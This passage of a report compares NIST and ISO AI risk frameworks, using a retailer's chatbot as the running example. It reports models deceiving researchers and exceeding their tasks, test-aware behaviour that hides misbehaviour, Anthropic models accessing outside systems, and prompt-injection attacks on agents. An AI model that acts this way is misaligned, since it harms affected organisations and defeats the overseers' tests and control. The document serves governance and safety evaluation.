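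To build on its certificate and meet Article 17, the vendor should compare its procedures with EN 18286 and fill the gaps. These will probably be in its regulatory strategy, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. It must then assess the ranking software itself against the Act, prepare the technical documentation, sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the system in the EU's database.

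Until then, the vendor could put this on its website:

> An accredited certifier has confirmed that our management system for developing recruitment software meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not cover compliance with the EU AI Act, which we are assessing separately.

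## What do the frameworks and standards say about generative AI?

NIST's guidance on generative AI lists twelve risks and 212 suggested actions. ISO/IEC 42001 has no section on generative AI. Its requirements apply to every kind of AI, so an organisation has to work out what they mean for a chatbot or an image generator. Neither document sets a limit on how often a generative system may be wrong.

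NIST's guidance on generative AI is in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a cross-sectoral companion profile to the AI RMF with the same main title. Most people call it the Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1. The Texas defence refers to it by name.

### The twelve risks

NIST says its twelve risks are either new with generative AI or made worse by it, but does not say which are which. The last column below is a judgement based on NIST's descriptions of the risks.

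| Risk | What it means | New or worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Help with making such weapons | Worse |
| Confabulation | False content presented with confidence | New |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or encouragement of self-harm or crime | Worse |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or inferences about it | Worse |
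| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | Worse |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Stereotypes, poorer results for some groups, and outputs that are too alike | Worse |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it | Worse |
| Information integrity | Misleading content in bulk, whether accidental or deliberate | Worse |
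| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself | Both |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets | Worse |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Worse |
| Value chain and component integration | Bought-in data, models or software that nobody has checked properly | Worse |

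Confabulation is the clearest case of a new risk. A language model produces text by predicting likely next words, and a likely sentence can be false. NIST also counts answers that contradict earlier output in the same conversation as confabulation. A false answer may come with a made-up source or chain of reasoning, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

Some of generative AI's information security risks are older than the technology, but prompt injection is new because it depends on a model that reads instructions and data as the same kind of text. An attacker can type a malicious instruction directly or plant it in a web page or email that the model will read later.

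Most of the other risks are old problems that have become easier to cause. Faking a photograph, for example, used to take some skill. NIST says that value chain problems also affect older AI. They are worse in generative AI because large models are so difficult to train that many products depend on the same few and share their flaws.

NIST considered only risks for which there was evidence in July 2024 and left out more speculative risks from future systems. Some of that evidence is now too old to rely on. For example, NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. Those studies tested models that were available by early 2024, so their results should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

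### How the suggested actions work

NIST attaches each action to a subcategory of the AI RMF and gives it a code. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under Measure 2.5. Labels beside each action show which of the twelve risks it addresses. NIST also lists the kinds of work involved, such as procurement or deployment, because a company that buys a model cannot do everything its developer can.

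Three examples show how the actions make general outcomes more specific:

- **GV-1.6-003** concerns the inventory of AI systems. An organisation should consider recording which underlying model each generative system uses, which version it is, what faults people have reported and who oversees it. If a vendor then announces a fault in one version, staff can quickly find every product that contains it.
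- **MP-4.1-008** concerns systems that move into new areas. The organisation reassesses the risks when it adapts a model, and sets up a warning for uses that its earlier assessment did not cover. A bank's budgeting assistant might start getting questions about divorce, for instance.
- **MS-2.5-001** warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. A model that passes a law exam may still give poor advice to a tenant who describes the problem badly and leaves out the important facts.

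The Profile's suggested actions cover 49 of the 72 subcategories. Measure has the most actions, with 72, followed by Govern with 58, Manage with 43 and Map with 39. NIST suggests nothing extra for the other 23 subcategories, including Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, and Manage 1.4, on residual risk. An organisation that read only the Profile would miss these two decisions, which are among the most important. NIST tells readers to keep using the AI RMF and its Playbook.

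The Profile also covers the risks unevenly. About a third of its actions are labeled for information integrity, 18 for confabulation and four for environmental impacts. The White House's instruction to remove references to misinformation does not name the Profile, but NIST would have to rewrite much of the Profile if it later aligned it with a revised AI RMF.

### The four main concerns

The Profile's coverage is uneven because NIST developed it with a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before release, content provenance and incident disclosure.

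NIST mostly advises organisations to extend their existing governance rules to generative AI. An organisation can apply its usual supplier checks to a company that sells models, and ask for a list of the product's software components. It may also need extra human review, because people use generative systems in so many ways. NIST also suggests a policy on which kinds of question a chatbot should refuse to answer.

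NIST acknowledges that testing before release has weaknesses. Developers often test models on fixed sets of questions in a laboratory, but real users phrase the same question in many ways, and small changes in wording can change the answer. NIST therefore recommends adding feedback from people outside the development team. Focus groups and surveys are useful early on. In field tests, people use the system under realistic conditions, and researchers study what they do with its answers. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail. NIST thinks members of the public, specialists and other AI systems may each find different faults, so a company that uses only its own engineers will probably miss some.

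Content provenance is a record of where content came from and how it has changed. A developer can attach this record to a file, or hide a watermark in an image or text as a pattern that software can detect. These techniques help people find out whether a photograph is synthetic. They help much less with false answers, since a watermarked answer can still be wrong.

NIST wrote in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. Volunteers and researchers had set up public databases, but each used its own criteria, and at least one selected incidents by how much press coverage they received. An error that embarrassed a famous company was therefore more likely to be included than one that harmed a few people and got little publicity. NIST suggested that organisations record incidents in a consistent form and share them.

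NIST has since returned to the subject with a May 2026 workshop of more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced a report on the findings in November. The planned next steps include updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what model developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users should each do. The report does not require anyone to disclose an incident.

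### How ISO/IEC 42001 applies

ISO/IEC 42001 reaches generative systems mainly through its controls on suppliers, data, the life cycle and information for users.

The supplier controls matter most to the many organisations that buy a model instead of training one. These organisations have to agree who is responsible for what, and make sure the supplier's work fits their own approach to responsible AI. The contract could specify who tests the model for harmful content and how much notice the supplier gives before replacing it. AI 600-1 can help them check the model itself. Quintino and colleagues, for example, use it as a basis for testing how well a model resists attack.

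The data controls are harder for a buyer to apply. They cover the source, quality and preparation of data, but NIST notes that most model developers do not disclose the specific sources of their training data. A buyer can still apply the controls to its own data, such as the past emails it uses to adjust a model or the manuals that a chatbot searches.

Under the life-cycle controls, the organisation sets test criteria, monitors the system in use and keeps logs. The controls on information cover what users need to know, and ISO's guidance suggests telling them that they are dealing with an AI system. The organisation also plans how to tell them about incidents.

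ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention confabulation, prompt injection, deepfakes or watermarks. Its "data provenance" control concerns the data that goes into a system, whereas NIST's content provenance also covers what comes out. The ISO standard's security guidance lists data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model theft. An organisation has to identify other threats through its own risk assessment. If a retailer's assessment left out prompt injection, an auditor who understood language models should ask why, but could not point to a clause that mentions it.

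NIST lists a crosswalk from AI 600-1 to Singapore's AI Verify, dated May 2025, but none from AI 600-1 to ISO/IEC 42001. A reader can instead find an action's subcategory and look it up in Microsoft's table, but that table's weaknesses still apply.

ISO and the IEC have drafted amendments on generative AI to two older standards, one on AI terminology and one on systems that use machine learning, and have started separate guidance on its risks. None of these would add a requirement to ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate for that standard would not show that an organisation had followed them.

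### Later additions

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". NIST has renamed its current AI projects but left earlier documents unchanged, which makes the newer names confusing.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), now called the Cyber SI Profile, adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF. In the preliminary draft, published in December 2025, NIST encourages organisations to secure their AI systems, use AI to defend themselves, and resist attackers who use AI.

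The draft gave each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. Many of the more than 1,400 comments were about this scale, which some readers found unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping it. NIST argued that priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and that a ranking could soon be out of date. Both points are reasonable, but a small firm that can afford only ten improvements this year would lose a useful hint about where to start.

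In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, expected the profile to be released that summer. In mid-November, NIST's web page for the project, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

The security control overlays are also unfinished. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. In May, Washington Technology reported that NIST planned to publish drafts one after another and finish by 2027. By 20 October 2026, NIST had listed only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI,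 which forecasts or ranks things instead of generating content. The overlay for generative assistants, such as chatbots, will take longer.

The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile for general-purpose models in November 2023, eight months before NIST's Profile, and updated it in January 2025. It published a profile for AI agents in February 2026. Both build on the AI RMF, but university researchers wrote them and they have no official standing. The profile for general-purpose models is mainly for the companies that develop such models. It gives high priority to setting limits for unacceptable risk under Map 1.5, one of the subcategories for which NIST's Profile suggests no actions.

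### A customer-service chatbot under both documents

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, returns and guarantees. It buys access to another company's language model and connects the model to the retailer's documents, so that the model looks up relevant passages before answering. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually reduces confabulation but does not prevent it.

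Chatbot mistakes can be expensive. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Suppose the retailer's managers decide to allow fabricated answers in no more than 0.5% of conversations. With 40,000 conversations a month, that allows up to 200. They might accept giving 200 customers the wrong delivery day, but not the wrong instructions for fixing a bookcase to a wall, so they should set a stricter limit for safety advice.

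The retailer can combine NIST's actions with ISO's requirements at each stage:

| Stage | NIST action | ISO/IEC 42001 | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | GV-1.3-002: minimum thresholds for approval | Clause 6.1.1 | Writes down the 0.5% limit and defines a fabricated answer |
| Choosing a model | GV-6.1-009: checks on vendors | Control A.10.3 | Searches incident databases and requires notice of model changes |
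| Testing | MS-2.5-003: checks on sources and citations | Control A.6.2.4 | Compares the answers with its own documents |
| Informing customers | MP-5.1-003: disclosure of AI use | Control A.8.2 | Says that AI is answering and how to reach a person |
| Monitoring | MG-4.1-002: monitoring after release | Control A.6.2.6 | Checks a random sample of conversations every month |
| Dealing with errors | MG-4.3-002: records of errors and near-misses | Control A.8.4 and Clause 10.2 | Tells affected customers and removes the cause |

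The chatbot confabulates if it invents a five-year guarantee, but not if it correctly quotes a returns policy that expired in March, because that error comes from the retailer's documents. The retailer should count both errors, since the customer gets a wrong answer either way, but record them separately because the remedies differ.

### How many test conversations are enough?

The retailer now has to find out whether the chatbot meets its limit. If a proportion p of conversations contain a fabricated answer, the probability of seeing none in n independent test conversations is

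(1 − p)ⁿ

For a chatbot exactly at the limit, p is 0.005. After 200 tests, the probability of a clean result is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a perfect score would be weak evidence. The probability falls to 5% only at 598 tests:

0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05

The retailer therefore needs about 600 conversations without a failure to support the 0.5% figure at 95% confidence. A chatbot that fails in 0.5% or more of conversations would pass this test by luck no more than one time in twenty. The "rule of three" approximates the number of conversations needed by dividing 3 by the limit (3 ÷ 0.005 = 600).

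Even a good chatbot could fail this test. One that fabricates an answer in 0.1% of conversations, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 600. The retailer could instead plan for about 950 conversations and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence. The retailer must choose the plan before testing. If it repeated the 600-conversation test up to ten times and stopped at the first clean result, a chatbot at the limit would pass about 40% of the time.

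The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that reviewers notice every fabrication. Thirty versions of each of 20 questions would not amount to 600 independent tests, because a model that answers one version correctly will probably get the others right too. If reviewers catch only 80% of the fabricated answers, the retailer needs about 750 clean conversations instead of 600.

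Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose 90% of customers ask routine questions, on which the chatbot fabricates 0.1% of the time, and 10% ask unusual ones, on which it fabricates 6% of the time:

overall rate = (0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.10 × 6%) = 0.69%

The chatbot is over the limit, but if staff wrote only routine test questions, it would have a 55% chance of a perfect score in 600 conversations. A random sample of questions that customers recently sent to human staff, with the spelling mistakes and missing details left in, would make a better test. It would still be imperfect, since people may ask a chatbot different things than they ask staff. That is a good reason to follow MS-4.2-002, in which NIST suggests evaluating the system in real situations to find problems that controlled tests miss.

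The retailer could begin with a small group of customers and have staff check the answers. It should test again if it adds a new kind of product or the supplier replaces the model. In MG-3.1-003, NIST suggests reassessing the risks after connecting a model to new documents and whenever the model is used for something the first tests did not cover.

Suppose that, in the first month after the full launch, reviewers check 1,000 random conversations and find 12 (1.2%) with fabricated answers. A chatbot within the limit would produce a result this bad less than one time in a hundred. Nine of the 12 concern guarantees on discontinued sofas, whose documents nobody had uploaded. In MG-3.2-009, NIST suggests retraining or withdrawing a model that performs outside the organisation's limits. Retraining would not supply the missing documents, so the retailer sends all questions about guarantees to human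 staff, adds the documents and tests those questions again before the chatbot resumes answering them. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires corrective action, such as making someone responsible for keeping the chatbot's documents complete.

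## Are they enough for generative models and agents?

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are nearly enough for a company that deploys a generative product, as long as it sets its own limits, tests against them and restricts what the product can do. They are not enough for a developer of the most capable models. Such a developer's mistakes can harm people far outside the company, and neither document sets a point at which the developer must stop or provides a reliable way to measure the worst dangers.

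### A retailer and a model developer

The furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot is a narrow product. The retailer knows roughly what customers will ask, can compare the chatbot's answers with its own documents, and can switch the chatbot off and let staff reply. Managing the risk gets harder if the retailer turns the chatbot into an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. If the agent can issue refunds, an attacker might persuade it to refund a sofa that nobody bought.

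The retailer can limit this loss without understanding the model. Ordinary software that the model cannot alter could cap total refunds at $2,000 in any 24 hours. If staff review the refunds every working morning, an attacker who starts just after Friday's review can take at most $6,000 before Monday's. An organisation that used either document properly would probably come up with a control like this.

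A developer has no equivalent of the refund limit, since thousands of companies may connect its model to tools it has never seen. Some of the danger also arises before any customer uses the model, because developers run unfinished models as agents in training and testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. Dhiman also sees existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act, falling further behind general-purpose and agentic AI.

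### No point at which to stop

NIST recommends halting work on a system whose risk is unacceptable, but leaves the company to decide what is unacceptable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which have hazard categories, each with required safeguards. AI has no common hazard scale, so a handful of developers write their own.

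Defenders of the two documents can reply that no single limit would suit both a spelling checker and a model that can write malware. Both documents also expect a company to set its own limit, and under NIST's Measure 2.6 a system's residual risk should not exceed it. This reply is a good one for the retailer, which chose a limit of 0.5% for fabricated answers and will bear much of the cost of exceeding it, through compensation and lost customers.

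The reply is much weaker for a developer whose model could contribute to a disaster. Suppose a release would earn $300 million in profit but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, so the expected harm to society exceeds the profit. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A board that considered only its shareholders would go ahead, and could record the decision as within its risk tolerance.

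OpenAI faced a real decision of this kind in 2026, though nobody has published figures for it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

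Manage 1.1 covers this decision, since it calls for organisations to determine whether development or deployment should proceed. ISO control A.6.2.5 requires an organisation to make sure a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. Neither would have changed the outcome, because OpenAI considered the question anyway and decided not to release the model. But OpenAI also set its own threshold for release, and a company with a lower threshold could have released the same model and still followed both documents. Still, the episode is evidence against the view that companies never stop unless a law makes them.

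A stopping rule can be a list of conditions for resuming work instead of a number. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and listed three changes to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made the changes and could resume most testing.

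A company could write a similar rule into its procedures under Manage 2.4, which covers switching systems off. The rule would state what triggers a pause, who can order one and what has to change before work restarts. It would be better to write the rule before an incident, when no launch date is at stake.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Measurement under either document is useful only if tests predict how a system will behave in use. Advanced models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. UK AISI calls this evaluation awareness and considers it a key issue for testing AI models generally. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants at an AI company. They also studied whether the models could distinguish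 such scenarios from real use.

Evaluation awareness can badly distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests:

measured rate = 10% × 2% = 0.2%

If the company's limit is 0.5%, the model passes even though its real rate is four times the limit. Running more tests only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

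Asking the model does not settle the matter either. When UK AISI questioned GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview about suspicious actions in tests, each model sometimes called its behaviour acceptable and sometimes unacceptable. Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes down while it works, which sometimes reveals how it understood the task. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

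NIST's framework allows for imperfect measurement. Under Measure 1.1, organisations record the risks they cannot measure, and under Measure 2.13 they evaluate whether their testing methods work. Evaluators are also trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. UK AISI used Petri, an open-source program for testing models, as the basis for a tool that imitates real use.

The retailer avoids most of the problem by checking real conversations every month. Some customers will get bad answers before anyone notices, but the retailer can usually correct the mistakes. A developer cannot rely on this method for a severe danger, because the first failure in real use might be the disaster it was trying to prevent.

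### Anthropic's test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed account of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected.

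Clause 8.1 and control A.10.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover outside suppliers, so they apply directly to the misconfiguration. NIST's nearest equivalents are under Govern 6. An auditor could have asked who checks that a partner's test environment is cut off from the internet, and how. If Anthropic had been able to give a good answer, the incidents would probably not have happened. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented them.

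A certificate does not ensure that anyone asks this question, though. Anthropic announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, before the incidents. The partner's environments could have been outside the certificate's scope, so the auditors may never have considered them.

The models' behaviour is a harder problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned in ways that favoured carrying on and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Measure 2.6, on safe failure, and ISO's control on verification and validation would both apply here.

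Anthropic had tested the models before release, but says its audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Neither NIST nor ISO would have supplied that exercise, because both let developers choose their own tests. Following their documents could have prevented the misconfiguration, but probably would not have revealed how the models would react to it.

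The documents are more useful after an incident. Anthropic's response resembled the corrective action that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The company notified the affected organisations, added tests for the behaviour and set requirements for partners that run such exercises. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's search for other cases also shows the limits of sampling in an audit. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six test runs. If each run had one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

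### NIST's attempt to supply measurements

In July, NIST (2026) announced a platform that could supply some of the missing measurements, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). It is a voluntary programme in which outside organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment to prevent contamination, in which a model's score is inflated because it was trained on the test data.

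AITE is still small, having launched with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). The tests all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tests, and to publish a leaderboard showing scores and their uncertainty. It gives no dates, because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

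Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety analysis, but NIST's documents describe performance tests. A model that excels at reading genomic images might still obey a malicious instruction in an email. Keeping the data secret also does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is more relevant because it covers agents and lets an organisation design its own test events. The retailer could create one event in which customers ask for refunds they are not owed, and another in which a product manual contains hidden instructions. It would still have to decide how many failures to accept.

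For developers, NIST is working on tests of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for comments on a draft. An agreed way to measure uplift would make it easier to set a common limit for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but this draft is still well short of an agreed method.

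### What a buyer cannot see

Companies that buy models cannot run many of these tests themselves. The retailer cannot inspect the training data or rerun the developer's safety tests, and it may not know when the developer has changed something. ISO's supplier controls require the retailer to check its supplier, but much of that checking consists of reading what the supplier chooses to publish.

Some of these publications are detailed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, sets out how the model could cause harm, how Anthropic assessed the risk and what evidence it used. It includes sections on hidden reasoning and on the model's ability to keep secrets. But Anthropic wrote the report about its own product, and a furniture retailer is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge the report.

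More access might help the retailer less than it hopes. Anthropic could examine the inner workings of its own models after the incidents, but still found only weak evidence on whether the models' written statements matched their internal states. Without seeing inside the model, the retailer can learn more by testing the finished chatbot on its own customers' questions, and it can restrict what the agent does, as with the refund limit.

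This is a reasonable answer for a single buyer, but it leaves out the risk that buyers share. If hundreds of retailers use the same model, one flaw can affect them all on the same day. Each retailer's risk assessment could be sound even if no one had assessed the combined damage. The developer is much better placed to do that than its customers.

### Models that change between audits

Auditors return to a certified company about once a year, but developers release models far more often, so a company could adopt and replace several models between audits. Gangwar reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with two more models the same month and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

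This criticism is partly misplaced, because the company has to reassess its risks after each significant change and the auditor's job is only to check that it did. The retailer could keep its 950 test conversations and repeat them for every new model. Reviewing the answers would take about 32 hours at two minutes per conversation, which is practical four times a year but hardly every week.

A new tool, a longer memory or wider permissions can also make an agent more dangerous without any change to its model. When the retailer first lets its chatbot issue refunds, it should treat this as a significant change and repeat the risk assessment, even if the supplier has changed nothing.

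Developers have less time to react because training keeps changing the model, and intermediate versions can already act as agents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused one of Anthropic's four incidents. A model that changes this often can't be supervised through yearly audits, so the developer has to build its checks into training and testing.

### The proof behind continuous monitoring

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, supporting continuous monitoring of AI systems instead of securing them once. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) links the AI RMF's four functions to guardrails, his term for the rules, filters and monitors that companies use to block forbidden prompts. He asks whether any finite set of guardrails can withstand every attack.

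His argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the length of the shortest program that can print a given text. A million repetitions of the letter A need only a very short program, whereas a million random letters need a program nearly as long as the text. The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a program length, such as one million bits. The number of programs up to that length is finite, and each prints at most one text.
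2. The number of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. Some forbidden prompts must therefore need a program longer than one million bits.
3. Suppose a checking system could prove this about a particular prompt. Someone could then write a search program that goes through all prompts and all possible proofs, finds such a prompt and prints it.
4. The search program would be short. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, and the fixed instructions might take another 10,000.
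5. A program of about 10,020 bits would then have printed a text that supposedly needs more than one million. This is a contradiction, so the checking system can never prove the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Vassilev gives another version for real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text at a time. Their possible prompts are finite in number but far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of only 100 fragments.

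NIST concludes that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. The theorem alone does not establish this, because the statement the checking system cannot prove is about program length. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program for it. A chatbot that refused every message would be useless, but it would block every malicious prompt, and the theorem would still hold.

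NIST's conclusion also rests on the very plausible assumption that a useful filter must judge the meaning of ordinary language and will sometimes get it wrong. Vassilev points out that a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He also cites research in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, which is a stronger reason for continuous monitoring than the theorem. The proof also doesn't show how to find a successful prompt or estimate how long an attacker would have to search.

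Vassilev's practical advice is sensible whether or not one accepts the proof. Companies should keep searching for harmful prompts, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He aims to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. If finding a working prompt costs $20,000, an attacker who can steal only $6,000 from the retailer has no financial reason to try. But if the same prompt works on ten retailers with the same model and refund limit, the attacker could take $60,000.

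The AI RMF already has outcomes for security testing, monitoring and recovery, and ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on monitoring and incidents. A company can follow Vassilev's advice within either document, but it can also run one test before launch and file the result, a practice NIST wants to end.

### Developers' own thresholds

Leading developers have tried to fill the gap with their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

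Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release, and at the higher "Critical" threshold, during development too. These thresholds specify the danger and the required response in advance, whereas NIST gives general advice about unacceptable risk.

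In ISO 31000's terms, the threshold is a risk criterion, the tests are the analysis, and the safeguards are the treatment. The method has a familiar weakness, since the developer writes the criterion and usually judges whether its own model has met it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but does not stop them from publishing weaker ones.

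Capability thresholds can also miss the problem that appeared in 2026. Anthropic's incidents and the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra concern how models behaved, not only what they could do. Two models could be equally skilled at hacking, but one might stop when it reached a real company's computer while the other carried on. A developer therefore needs limits for behaviour as well as capability, though a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

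### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to an outside rulebook. Independent experts wrote it to help developers meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The furniture retailer would therefore not need to follow that chapter, but it could benefit from the one on the information developers give to companies building on their models.

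A developer that signs the code agrees to write a safety and security framework, assess specified risks, and go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. Much of this follows the ISO pattern:

| ISO-style risk management | Developers' own frameworks | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria before assessing | Capability thresholds | Written criteria for acceptable systemic risk |
| Identify risks | Each developer's list of dangerous abilities | Four required risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, plus any others the developer identifies |
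| Analyse and evaluate them | Tests against the thresholds | Tests, expert judgement and estimates of risk |
| Treat them | Safeguards for each threshold | Safety and security measures |
| Approve the residual risk | A decision by the company's leaders | A decision on whether to proceed, with reasons in a report to the EU's AI Office |

The code also divides responsibility for risk inside the company. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this part, Commitment 8, and lists four responsibilities:

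- risk oversight, in which a board or similar body supervises how the company manages risk
- risk ownership, in which managers answer for the risks that their own teams create
- risk support and monitoring, in which specialists help those managers and keep watch on what they do
- risk assurance, in which internal or outside auditors check whether the arrangements work.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics in its clauses on leadership, assigned responsibilities, internal audit and management review. The code separates the roles more clearly, as banks and other companies have long done to keep people from checking their own work. At Anthropic, for example, a risk owner would have been responsible for the partner's test environments, and someone else would have checked that the owner had verified the environments were offline.

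Commitment 8 also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. ISO/IEC 42001 has a general clause on resources, but specifying computing power is especially useful because a safety team cannot run large tests if product teams are using all the machines. The report adds recommendations and a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act's duties still apply to companies that do not sign, and the Commission can fine companies that breach those duties. This gives the code more force than the AI RMF or an ISO certificate. But developers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could sign the same code and accept different levels of risk.

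The American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would remove that choice. NIST, national laboratories, and security and health agencies would define common hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. UK AISI says it does not want to impose requirements and prefers to develop good practice with industry first, which can later inform formal standards. Six months is very little time to agree on hazard levels while NIST is still asking for comments on how to measure uplift. But if governments wait for better measurements, developers will keep choosing their own limits.
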